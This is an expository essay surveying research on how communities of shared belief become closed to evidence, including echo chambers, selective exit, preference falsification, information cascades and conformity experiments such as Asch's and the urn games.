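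In an epistemic bubble, outside views don't reach the members. This can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics. They are all intelligent and reliable, and he would hear about all the new developments in opera and ballet, but he might not notice his country sliding into fascism. A bubble can also make its members too confident. If someone who believes in the paleo diet picks her advisers because they believe in it too, their agreement is very little evidence that she is right, even if each of them reached the belief independently.

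In an echo chamber, people hear outside views but have learned to distrust those who hold them. Nguyen defines it as a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders and must accept certain core beliefs to belong, including some that justify this difference in trust. He draws on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella about the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media as a whole and gave his listeners reasons to think that anyone who disagreed with him was dishonest. Nguyen also believes he has seen echo chambers form around liberal activism, child-rearing philosophies, CrossFit and some academic subdisciplines.

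Exposure to the missing facts or arguments can break up a bubble, because its members have no particular reason to reject them. In an echo chamber, exposure may do nothing or make matters worse. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, the theory that a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child trafficking ring. A believer went there with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to police. Members of the online forum where he had learned of the theory decided that he was a paid actor, and took this as further proof of a conspiracy.

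Several studies have found that most people see news from across the political spectrum, and some researchers concluded that worries about echo chambers were exaggerated. Nguyen replies that these studies are evidence only against bubbles. Someone can read the other side's newspaper every morning and believe none of it. To detect an echo chamber, researchers would have to measure whom people trust as well as what they see.

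Nguyen thinks that escaping an echo chamber may require a "radical rebooting" of a person's whole belief system, since she can't repair it piece by piece while her beliefs about whom to trust stay in place. He also thinks that people probably build echo chambers on purpose, or at least maintain them, because they are useful for keeping power. The Lyme simulations give some reason to doubt that this is always true. Everybody in them sees all the evidence and nobody is seeking power, yet some members still end up completely closed to evidence from others. These members have no doctrine that outsiders should be distrusted, so they don't fit Nguyen's full definition, but a leader who wanted to introduce one would be adding it to distrust that already existed.

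In an earlier essay, *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argued that many extremists, including terrorists, are not stupid, insane or badly educated. His explanation, as summarised in the Bend Bulletin's *Politics' 'crippled epistemology'* (2012), is that they draw on very few sources, all of which support what they already believe, and often listen only to one another. This describes a bubble more than an echo chamber, because it explains why a member doesn't know the case against her view but not why she rejects that case when she hears it.

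How much blame a group member deserves for having so few sources depends partly on how that happened. The University of Oslo's *Rationalising extremism* contrasts children who grow up in an isolated commune with members of an online conspiracy group. The children follow reasonable norms, because they trust the only authorities they have and believe what the available evidence supports. People online can choose sources that agree with them.

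### Warning members what critics will say

Leaders can prepare members for outside criticism. In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby studied statements of the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". By mentioning q, the speaker suggests that she has already taken it into account, without having to refute or even deny it.

Begby argues that such a warning can change how a listener should respond to later evidence, as well as how she will respond. If she has good reason to trust the speaker's conclusion, she also has good reason to trust the speaker's judgement of the evidence, and the warning is part of that judgement. He also argues from probability that the more strongly someone expects a piece of evidence, the less it should change her mind.

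Suppose a member is 80 percent sure of her group's doctrine. She thinks critics would be 90 percent likely to raise a certain objection if the doctrine were false, but only 30 percent likely if it were true. When she hears the objection, her odds that the doctrine is true fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57 percent. But suppose her leader had already convinced her that critics are hostile and would raise the objection regardless. She would then think it 90 percent likely whether the doctrine was true or false, so hearing it would leave her at 80 percent.

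Nguyen adds that when critics say what the leader predicted, the member may trust the leader more because the prediction came true. But this is a mistake by her own reasoning. If critics will object whether or not the doctrine is true, their objections are no evidence that the leader is right about it.

In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) accepts that warning people that others will disagree can persuade them, but denies that such warnings have any rational force of their own. If a stranger says it is two o'clock but warns that others may say four, it is sensible to trust her less than if she had given no warning. Begby's answer to such cases is that pre-emption works best where people expect hostility, as in politics. So Butzer imagines asking a passer-by about a Supreme Court ruling on abortion. She gives her opinion and warns that others will disagree, but it would be absurd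 to ignore the next person who disagrees just because she had predicted it. The same warning from a professor of constitutional law could justify ignoring someone in a bar, but only because the professor knows more, so it would not justify ignoring another scholar of equal standing.

Butzer seems right that the warning can have no more authority than the speaker already has. But this does little to protect a committed member, who usually thinks she has years of evidence that her leaders are reliable. His last example is more useful to her. She can ask whether she would still dismiss the objection if it came from someone who knew as much as her leader does, and whether her group has taught her to think that no such outsider exists.

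### How much to rely on one another

A group can also stop responding to evidence when its members trust each other too much and nobody distrusts outsiders at all. Kong, Leonard and Hein (2026), in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making*, simulated groups that have to keep track of something that changes. The truth flips back and forth between +1 and −1. Each member gets a noisy reading of it and combines this with the messages she receives from k others:

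estimate = (own reading + ω × sum of messages) / (1 + kω)

The number ω is the weight a group member puts on each message compared with her own reading. Raising ω from zero at first makes the group more accurate, because the random errors in people's readings cancel out. But it also makes the group slower to notice when the truth has flipped, and beyond some point the delays reduce accuracy more than the cancelling improves it.

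What happens past that point depends on what people tell each other. Accuracy declines gradually if they share their readings or exact estimates, but it collapses suddenly if they see only each other's yes-or-no choices or listen only to the strongest few messages. The group can then do worse than if its members had ignored one another. If a member watches eight others who all still act as if the truth were −1 after it has flipped to +1, and ω is 4, their messages add up to −32. She will change her mind only if her own reading is above 32, even though the true value is 1. The others are also waiting for extreme readings. A member who watches only one other person needs a reading above 4, and in the simulations the people with the fewest sources were the first to notice a change.

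Kong and colleagues call this state an echo chamber, although it involves no distrust of outsiders. They found a remedy that doesn't require anyone to choose exactly the right weight. Each member occasionally learns whether her latest choice was correct. If it was wrong, she stops listening to the others, and she starts again only when a later check shows that she is wrong again. Some members then rely only on their own readings, and the group starts to follow the truth again. Those who still listen benefit most, because what they hear is now more informative. Kong and colleagues designed the model with insect colonies, animal groups and neural circuits in mind. A human group could use the same remedy for questions that events settle fairly quickly, but it would hardly work for the kind of belief that Joshi worries about, where members may never find out that they were wrong.

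In *Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026), people have more influence when they seem more confident. (This is not the Banerjee of the restaurant example.) The simulated people belong to two communities and choose repeatedly between two options, one of which is rewarded more often. Those who decide quickly and on strong feelings are more confident, and others give their choices more weight. Confidence does not depend directly on being right, so someone with a strong false belief has as much influence as someone with an equally strong true one.

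A moderate amount of social influence helped both communities find the better option. Stronger influence often turned an early mistake into a lasting one. The mistake tended to spread to both communities if they had close links, and they tended to keep disagreeing if they had few. Bontemps and Banerjee measured the total reward that 400 people lost over 300 rounds by not always choosing the better option. In three scenarios they chose as illustrations, the loss was 450 when both communities got the answer right, 5,998 when they stayed divided, and 11,988 when both got it wrong.

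Shared error did twice as much harm as lasting disagreement mainly because, when two communities of equal size disagree about two options, half the people are right. The ratio would be different in a group with one small dissenting faction. Across the wider range of settings, agreement on the wrong option was the most common outcome in 51 percent of the combinations tested, and agreement on the right one in 24 percent. Those percentages depend on which settings were tested.

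The two sets of simulations suggest different views on whether a lasting split is harmful. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people who trust each other's evidence usually end up agreeing on the truth, so a permanent faction is nearly always a loss. In Bontemps and Banerjee's model, strong influence between the two sides can lead both to the wrong answer, while a split at least keeps the better option in use. So it matters a good deal whether closer contact would give each side the other's results or mostly expose it to the other's confidence.

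## Models of exit and silence: how doubt disappears from view

In the models so far, a group's beliefs change because its members change their minds. A group can also start to look more certain without any member becoming more certain, because the doubters have left or stopped saying what they think.

### When the doubters leave

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, people mainly respond by leaving, which he called exit, or complaining, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries instead of pressing for better trains. The managers no longer heard those customers' complaints, and they could do without their money because the state covered the railways'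 losses. Loyalty can help by keeping dissatisfied people around long enough to be heard.

The members who doubt most are often the most likely to leave a community of shared belief. Their departure, called selective exit, leaves the remaining members more convinced on average. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared this to cooling a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape. He was looking for an alternative to cognitive dissonance, the usual explanation of why some cults seem more fanatical after a prophecy fails. In that explanation, members who have given away their property cannot bear to admit a mistake, so they talk themselves into believing more strongly.

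Suppose five members of a group are 90 percent confident in its doctrine and five are 50 percent confident, for an average of 70 percent. Then a prediction fails and everyone's confidence drops by ten points, to 80 and 40, which lowers the average to 60. The five members at 40 percent leave, since they now think the doctrine is probably false. Average confidence among those who remain is 80 percent, ten points higher than the group's average before the failure, although all ten original members have become less sure.

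The departures also make the next correction harder. If all ten had stayed and talked until they agreed, giving everyone's view equal weight, they would have settled at 60 percent, and one more failure of the same size would have brought them down to 50. The five who remain would need three more such failures to reach 50.

Yudkowsky adds that the people who stay may then become more extreme as individuals, because they hear only one another. He describes a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. A few social democrats on it kept insulting the libertarians. Most of the libertarians left, most of the rest stopped posting, and the remaining group moved well to the left. All his examples are anecdotes, and he has no measurements of what anyone believed. Some religious groups have lost members after failed predictions, but we can call this selective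 exit only if we know that the people who left had doubted more than those who stayed.

He advises groups to wait until well after it seems justified before ejecting a dissenter. Once the most extreme critic has gone, someone milder becomes the odd one out, and the group may eject her too. He still thinks that an online forum has to exclude trolls, and that a technical mailing list may have to exclude well-meaning people who don't know the subject.

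### When the doubters keep quiet

Preference falsification means yielding to social pressure by publicly stating a view one does not hold, as some Soviet biologists did when the state backed a theory they thought was wrong. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In Kuran's model, a person's private preference is the one she would express in a secret ballot. In public, she weighs her reputation, which depends on how many people openly support each side, against the discomfort of lying. She ignores her effect on the outcome because one person among so many has little influence.

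In a simple version of this, each side rewards its open supporters in proportion to its share of the group, and lying costs a doubter an amount c on the same scale. She will speak once the share of open doubters reaches:

(1 − c) / 2

Someone who doesn't mind lying at all waits until half the group has spoken. Someone with a c of 1 will speak alone.

Suppose all ten members of a religious order have privately stopped believing in its founder. Ruth hates lying and will admit her doubt whatever the others do. Sam, whose c is 0.8, will speak if one other person has. Tess will speak if two have, Omar if three have and Vera if four have. The other five don't mind lying, so each will speak only once five have. Ruth speaks first, followed by Sam, Tess, Omar and Vera, and then the other five speak too.

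Now suppose Sam minds lying slightly less, so his c is 0.6 and he waits for two people to speak before he does. Ruth speaks and nobody follows. A secret ballot would find ten doubters in either case, but a visitor would hear from all ten in the earlier case and only from Ruth in this one.

Kuran gives several examples of people who mistook such silence for support. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) makes the same argument about Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising.

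The theory is plausible because nobody can see the thresholds, but this also makes it hard to test. After a revolution, an analyst can always find a set of thresholds that fits it, and another set that fits a country where nothing happened. A stronger test would need something like a secret ballot held before the event.

Sam might know that everyone else doubts the founder and still not want to be the second to say so, but people in his position often don't know. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm or belief but wrongly think that most of the others accept it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) mentions several cases. Researchers in the 1930s observed members of a religious community who publicly condemned gambling, smoking and drinking but did all three in private. White Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated how many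 other whites supported segregation. In the 1990s, students at one university were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students to be.

### Enforcing a rule one rejects

If people keep quiet only because they wrongly expect punishment, one person who speaks out unharmed can show them their mistake, like the child in Hans Christian Andersen's story who says the emperor is naked. But in some groups the punishment is real, and some of the people who punish others may secretly have doubts too. Centola and colleagues suggest that they do it to look sincere. Others may suspect that a member who merely obeys just wants approval, so she also criticises someone who disobeys, as a true believer would.

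One simulation placed 1,000 people on a grid, where each could see eight neighbours. Five were true believers who always obeyed a norm, and 995 were sceptics who privately opposed it. Each sceptic had a strength of conviction, S, between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on a sceptic was the share of her neighbours who were enforcing the norm minus the share who were enforcing its opposite. She obeyed the norm if the pressure was greater than S, and also enforced it if the pressure was greater than S + 0.125. The added 0.125 represented the burden of enforcement.

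The five believers had no effect when everyone could see everyone else, and they also failed to spread the norm when they were scattered across the grid. But when they lived next to each other, the norm usually took over. A sceptic with three believers among her eight neighbours feels a pressure of 0.375, which is enough to make her an enforcer if her S is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of the sceptics. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on her neighbours, and eventually the believers can stop enforcing because the sceptics are doing it for them. Adding five sceptics with convictions as strong as the believers' did not prevent this.

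The norm never spread when links to people chosen at random replaced more than about a tenth of the links between neighbours. These distant contacts gave the sceptics a more accurate idea of how few people supported the norm. Zollman's doctors did better with fewer links, but they were sharing honest results that were sometimes misleading, whereas the sceptics mostly saw their neighbours pretending to support the norm.

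Close contact may be less harmful in real groups than on the grid. Centola and colleagues cite research on five vegetarian housing cooperatives, where students overestimated support for dietary rules that members enforced in public and broke in private. But the students judged support more accurately where the group's structure encouraged local contact, because people admitted their lapses to close friends, which agents in the simulation cannot do.

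Another odd result of the model is that the norm collapses if enforcers gradually come to believe in it. Converts have nothing to hide, so they stop trying to prove their sincerity, and with less pressure on them the remaining sceptics begin to disobey. In one run, two-thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply. The result depends on assuming that converts have weak convictions and don't much care what their neighbours do, which describes many real converts poorly.

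### The wine and text experiments

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, looked for this behaviour in the laboratory. They told 52 students that they would taste three non-alcoholic wines in groups of six. All three came from the same bottle, but one had vinegar in it. Each student saw four other tasters' ratings before giving her own, and a fifth taster's ratings afterwards. A computer generated all five sets of ratings. The first four tasters praised wine A and rated wine B, which was identical, even lower than the one with vinegar. The fifth dissented and gave A and B the same high mark.

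Of the 51 students whose data remained, 27 rated B below A. The students then graded one another's tasting ability, half in front of the group and half anonymously. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the other tasters when grading in front of the group, but above them when grading anonymously. Those who had not gone along graded the dissenter above the others in both conditions.

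In another experiment, 76 students read a passage from a hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The passage was attributed to an invented Harvard professor. On a scale where an A counts as 4, students who graded it privately gave it 1.56 on average, while those who graded it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it 2.73. Again, students who had praised the text graded a lone critic lower than everyone else in public, but about the same in private.

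Enforcing a shared opinion also seems to help people hide their doubts about it. The researchers told 45 other students about someone who had publicly praised the same text, and asked them to guess that person's private opinion of it on a ten-point scale. The average guess was 7.73 if the person had also given a critic a low mark for competence, and 6.31 if not. But in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point to accounts in which audiences were often quick to suspect that enforcers were hiding doubts, and they ran experiments to find out when people suspect this.

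These are small studies. Some of the 27 students who preferred wine A may have meant it, since people who tasted the wines without group influence did not all rate A and B equally. In a pilot with 18 students, the students refused to go along with a majority that praised the vinegar wine. Willer and colleagues conclude that people may need to be somewhat unsure before they will enforce a false view, at least when the pressure is mild. Their participants were also strangers at computers who had little to lose. Members of a church or a party might enforce more because they have much more to lose, but the experiments did not test that.

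### Cascades of reputation

People who follow a majority to protect their standing can produce the same sequence of choices as people who follow it to learn the truth. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call the first process a reputational cascade and the second an informational one. In a reputational cascade, a person asks what the community will think of her if she doesn't endorse its view. In an informational cascade, she asks what the community believes because she wants to know what is true. (They use the second term more loosely than the 1992 models do. In their version people grow more confident with every additional believer, which makes it closer to a deference cascade.)

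The two usually occur together. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. As more people repeat a claim, examples of it become easier to recall and questioning it becomes riskier. Activists can start such a cascade deliberately by publicising a striking case. This sometimes does good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

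One of their cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump, where they think public alarm went well beyond the evidence. They imagine a resident who thinks her neighbours are overreacting and can at first share her doubts with other sceptics. As the alarm grows, fewer people admit to having doubts. She starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious, and eventually joins in. When people are afraid to voice their doubts, later on those doubts may not occur to anyone.

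The right remedy depends on which motive is stronger. A single published trial could end the farmers' cascade, but it might change nothing if the farmers already knew the seed was bad and were afraid to say so.

### Telling exit, silence and persuasion apart

Suppose a group of ten has an average confidence of 70 percent, and a year later a survey that members sign gives an average of 80. Selective exit, silence or sincere persuasion could each produce that result. An observer could distinguish them by checking who has left, asking the same questions anonymously, and comparing each person's answers with her own from the year before:

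| | Members remaining | Signed survey | Anonymous survey | Change among those who stayed (anonymous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective exit | 5 | 80% | 80% | Down 10 points |
| Silence | 10 | 80% | 60% | Down 10 points |
| Sincere persuasion | 10 | 80% | 80% | Up 10 points |

The top row is the earlier example of the failed prediction. An observer with only an anonymous survey could not distinguish it from persuasion, because the people who remain really are 80 percent confident. The observer would also need earlier answers from either the five who stayed or the five who left.

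The best sign that members are keeping doubts to themselves is a gap between their signed and anonymous answers. Willer and colleagues reason this way about the wine tasters, who would have marked the dissenter down in private too if the majority had really convinced them. The method works only if members trust the promise of anonymity. Comparing what someone tells two different audiences is less reliable because, as Kuran and Sunstein point out, she may be adjusting her opinion for both.

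A survey can also come too late to detect doubt. By the time researchers question the Love Canal resident, she may sincerely believe what she at first only pretended to believe, so her signed and anonymous answers would match. Researchers would then count her as persuaded, although nobody had given her new evidence about the waste.

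## Laboratory experiments on copying other people's judgements

Models of copying assume particular ways of weighing other people's opinions against one's own evidence, and experiments can measure how people actually weigh them. People copy too little in some experiments and too much in others, and the difference seems to depend partly on how good their own evidence is.

### Guessing the urn

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the cascade model into a game with two urns. Urn A held two light balls and one dark, and urn B held one light and two dark. The experimenters secretly picked an urn at random. Six students then took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they thought it came from. A correct guess earned money.

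A light ball makes urn A twice as likely as urn B. If the first two students both say A, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. A dark ball drawn by the third student only cuts them to 2 to 1, so she should still say A, and a cascade should begin. In the main version of the game, early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough that a cascade should have formed in 56 rounds, and one did in 41 of them. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn. One in five should do so if every student reasons perfectly and follows her own ball when the evidence is balanced.

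These cascades don't prove that the students reasoned as the model assumes. In this game, someone who counts the colours and picks the more common one gives the same answers as someone who uses Bayes' rule. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested experimentally whether cascades happen for the right reasons, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than Bayes' rule did.

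Cascades are also less permanent than the model predicts. In *Self-correcting information cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues studied much longer sequences of decisions. Under the model, a cascade should last to the end of the sequence once it starts, but cascades formed, collapsed and formed again. When a new cascade reversed the previous one, the change was usually to the correct answer.

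### How much people trust their own evidence

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) combines data from 13 experiments of this kind, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. For each situation, Weizsäcker compared how often participants' private signals were wrong with how often participants went against them. Someone who judges perfectly and only wants to be right will go against her signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the signal was more than about twice as likely to be wrong as right. In situations where following others was the better choice, participants earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

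Such stubbornness can help the group, as with the farmers and their seed. If the urn players copy only when the odds against their own ball are worse than 2 to 1, a cascade needs a lead of three guesses to start, rather than two. The chance that they settle on the wrong urn then falls from one in five to one in nine.

In *The Wisdom Of Others*, Hanson suggests that people who want to impress an audience have a reason to avoid copying others, because copying makes them look unsure of their own information and ability. A researcher who commented on his post said that in their own data, from outside the laboratory, worries about reputation instead made people conform more.

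Weizsäcker's method of measuring the bias also had a problem because it relied on the draws that happened to occur, as Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment with the same title as his paper. Participants knew how reliable their signals were. But over a limited number of rounds, signals with a two-in-three chance of being right may be right 60 or 75 percent of the time by luck, and Weizsäcker evaluated participants' choices as if they should have known how their luck had turned out. In four sets of experimental sessions, his method implied that even the first player, who had nobody to follow, should go against her own signal. When Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors applied the method to simulated players who judged the evidence correctly apart from random slips, these players also looked reluctant to follow others.

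They repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, using 30,683 decisions that mostly came from the same experiments. The reluctance shrank but did not disappear:

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one's own signal is wrong at which the average person abandons it | 68% | 61% |
| The same threshold as odds | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| How often people followed others when they should have | 44% | 60% |

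When people should have followed others, they earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have brought them, according to the corrected figures. This probably isn't comparable with Weizsäcker's 53 percent, which seems to be a share of the prize for being right every time, and nobody could manage that with such noisy signals. The correction is convincing because no participant could have known how the draws would turn out. In the corrected results, people still relied too much on their own evidence, but only moderately.

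Even this smaller bias may come from the design of the game. After the first few turns, following others is nearly always the right move, so almost any mistake will look like too much trust in oneself. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, therefore made each member of a group of four choose, before guessing the urn, whether to draw a ball or see the earlier players' guesses.

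In theory, the first three players should draw a ball. The third would do no better by looking at the two earlier guesses instead, even if both honestly reflect a draw. Both guesses are right 4/9 of the time, and they disagree another 4/9 of the time, when she has to guess at random. She would therefore be right 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 of the time, the same as if she drew a ball. The fourth player should look at the guesses, because the majority of three independent guesses is right 74 percent of the time.

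By the third turn, most participants had switched from drawing a ball to looking at other people's guesses, which was too early. Some players had already copied, and others had guessed against the information they had chosen to see, so the guesses were less reliable than they looked. Even the fourth player would have done better to draw a ball. This time, participants usually relied too much on other people's judgement. Players in second place were also more likely to draw a ball when later players would see their guess than when nobody would. That fits Hanson's suggestion, although they may just have wanted to give the others something useful.

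### Counting the same evidence twice

In the cascade model, everyone knows that later followers' choices add no evidence. Whether real people know this matters more for a community of shared belief than whether they copy slightly too much or too little on average.

In an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer (*Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, 2018), seven players received signals that were right two times in three, and their guesses became public one at a time. Eight other players watched these guesses and then made their own, which nobody else saw. The watchers' private signals were weak, medium or strong, and they knew which kind they had.

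A row of matching public guesses, however long, turned out to contain the information of at most two medium signals, or odds of about 4 to 1. The best response to a long row of contrary guesses therefore depends on the watcher's own signal:

| Watcher's signal | How often it is right | Odds it gives | Best response to a long contrary row | What people tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 times in 21 | 4 to 3 | Follow the row | Gave their own signal too much weight |
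| Medium | 14 times in 21 | 2 to 1 | Follow the row | Chose fairly well |
| Strong | 18 times in 21 | 6 to 1 | Keep to the signal | Followed the row |

The average watcher with a strong signal abandoned it once contrary guesses outnumbered those agreeing with it by at least four. This was a mistake because the four extra guesses were not four separate signals. If they had been, their combined odds of 16 to 1 would have outweighed her 6 to 1. As a result, people with strong signals earned less than they would have without seeing the guesses.

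People with a weak signal made the opposite mistake and copied too little. When they saw one contrary guess, the odds were 1.75 to 1 in its favour, but they followed it only slightly more often than their own signal. People apparently don't adjust enough for the quality of their own evidence. This would help to explain why the urn experiments, where private signals are usually modest, mostly found too little copying. It would also make a group's errors harder to correct, because people with unusually good evidence, who could put the group right, would give that evidence too little weight.

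March and Ziegelmeyer then varied where the public guesses came from. When participants knew that the guesses came from computers that reasoned perfectly, 44 percent were conformists, who copied too much, and 16 percent were dissenters, who relied too much on their own signals. When the guesses came from other people, 34 percent were conformists and 49 percent were dissenters. A little doubt about the other players' competence partly protected people from double counting. Members of a community who regard one another as unusually careful thinkers may behave more like the participants who watched the computers.

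In another experiment, by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, people acted in groups, and each group saw what the previous group had done. When the members of a group have all seen the same earlier choices, their own choices repeat the information in those earlier ones. A rational observer has to subtract this repetition, which sometimes means going against what she sees. According to March and Ziegelmeyer, participants largely ignored the repetition and imitated too much.

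People seem to overlook that agreement is weaker evidence when informants could have copied one another, even when a researcher points out the difference in how the informants reported. In *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, Richardson, Davis and Keil describe experiments in which several informants each drew a ball from an urn with an 80 to 20 mix of colours and said which colour they thought was more common. In one arrangement the informants spoke in turn and heard one another, and in the other each told only the participant. Participants trusted unanimous informants equally in both. When participants were shown both arrangements and asked whether either was more informative, between 35 and 40 percent chose each and the other quarter thought it made no difference. In similar experiments, people became sceptical only when one informant disagreed with the others or when all the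 informants had looked at the same ball.

The mistake is small here. Three independent draws of the same colour give odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. If the third speaker would have agreed with the first two whatever she drew, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Richardson and his co-authors also argue that such bare tasks give people no reason to suspect influence, since the informants have no personalities or motives. But the difference would be much larger with a hundred speakers and weaker evidence, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people would correct for it.

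### Going along with an obvious mistake

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s used a task that people almost never get wrong when they do it alone. He showed a group a line and asked which of three others was the same length. All but one of the people in the room were working for him, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant spoke. Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8 percent of those trials. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors.

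Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Bern with 210 people, mostly students, each in a room with five actors. The participants gave wrong answers on an average of 33 percent of the critical trials, ranging from 10 percent on one trial to 47 percent on another. Offering one Swiss franc for each right answer reduced the average to 25 percent, the same as an earlier meta-analysis found across 44 close replications of Asch's study. Of the personality traits they measured, only openness was clearly related to how much people conformed. Intelligence and self-esteem were not, so a group can't rely on its intelligent or self-assured members to resist.

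Paying people for correct answers doesn't always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 experiment in which payment roughly halved the error rate on an easy task but increased conformity on a hard one. This makes sense if people conform for two reasons. When the answer is obvious, they copy mainly to avoid embarrassment, and money gives them a reason to put up with it. When the answer is hard to see, other people's answers are useful evidence, and someone with money at stake will pay more attention to them.

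The participants in Bern also answered five political questions after hearing the actors agree on an answer. 72 percent of participants said that trade unions should have more power when the actors had said so, compared with 29 percent when the actors had said they shouldn't. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader treat this as close to the 33 percent for judgements of lines, but the 38 points is the gap between groups pressured in opposite directions. If the pressure worked equally well in both directions, it moved answers by about 19 points each way. Franzen and Mader also note that the statements were moderate and that participants may rarely have thought about them.

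*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that the usual textbook account of Asch's work as a story about conformity is selective, since about 68 percent of the answers on critical trials were independent and a sizeable minority of participants never conformed. A group in which two-thirds of answers are independent still has plenty of correct answers to help it fix its mistakes, unless it punishes the people who give those answers or asks everyone to speak in an order that lets the wrong answer build up first.

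People seem to understand quite well that others may publicly agree with a view they privately reject, at least when they can see a motive for conforming. Richardson and his colleagues asked 238 people to imagine a team of five choosing between two designs for a model plane. The first member to speak preferred the yellow design, and the other four privately preferred the blue one. When the researchers described the first speaker as very popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one of the others to switch to yellow in public, and 52 expected all four to. When they didn't mention popularity, the figures were 46 and 19 out of 120. In both versions, about three-quarters of participants expected all four to still prefer blue privately.

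When participants were asked which design was really better, they relied on the team's private opinions rather than its expected vote. But the researchers had drawn these opinions in thought bubbles above the team members' heads. A newcomer to a real group has to guess what members privately think, and may have heard only their votes.

### Whether seeing other estimates makes a group wiser

Numerical estimates allow a finer test than a choice between two urns because they show how far each person moves. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions on topics such as Swiss crime and geography. The students estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's estimates, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates. Seeing other estimates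 made the group's answers less diverse and the students more confident, but it did not make the group's average significantly more accurate.

This doesn't mean that the exchange was useless to the students. For any set of estimates, the following is true:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

Suppose the true answer is 70, and two people guess 40 and 80. Their average is 60, which is off by 10. Their squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. That is the sum of the squared error of their average guess (100) and the variance of the guesses (400). After comparing guesses, they move to 55 and 65. The average guess is still 60, but the average squared error has fallen to 125. Both guesses are now closer to the truth, but an outsider who uses them to judge the range of possible answers would be misled, because the true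 answer lies between 40 and 80 but not between 55 and 65.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the average can also improve. They ran a similar experiment online with 1,360 people and controlled who saw whose estimates. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate after people revised their answers, mainly because people whose first estimates were good tended to change them less. In the example, if the person who said 80 moves to 70 and the less accurate one moves from 40 to 60, their average rises from 60 to 65.

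When one person sat at the centre of the network and everyone else could see her estimate, the group became more accurate if her first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Otherwise, the group tended to become less accurate. The simple averaging model predicts this for a star-shaped network like Mary's.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Everyone in Lorenz's groups could have equal influence, so Becker's results imply that the groups' average estimates should have improved somewhat. But a dozen small groups could easily be too few to show a modest improvement. Becker's larger experiment is better evidence about the average, while Lorenz's finding about confidence is more relevant to a community whose members take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

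Copying can also help people who already have all the evidence. In *Learning through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues compared people who saw only a shared set of data with people who also saw what others had chosen. The choices contained no new information, but the people who saw them chose the best option more often. Someone who misreads the data can still see that most people have drawn a different conclusion.

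### Agreeing on a favourite that isn't better

In the standard model, sharing results prevents a cascade. But *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) shows that sharing results can still lead a group to a false consensus when people learn only about the options they try.

Two thousand people recruited online played managers who hired from ten groups of candidates, which differed only in the colour of their icons. In each of 50 rounds, each manager chose a group, learned whether the hire had succeeded, and received more pay if it had. Some managers worked alone, while others belonged to teams of ten whose members saw all of one another's choices and results.

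When one colour was better, the teams found it sooner and earned 17 percent more than people working alone. When all ten colours were equally good, sharing did not make the teams more successful, but they still concentrated their hiring on a few colours. In more than 78 percent of the trials, a single colour received over half of the hires in the last round. One participant said that seeing virtually everybody else choose the same candidate had helped settle their own choices.

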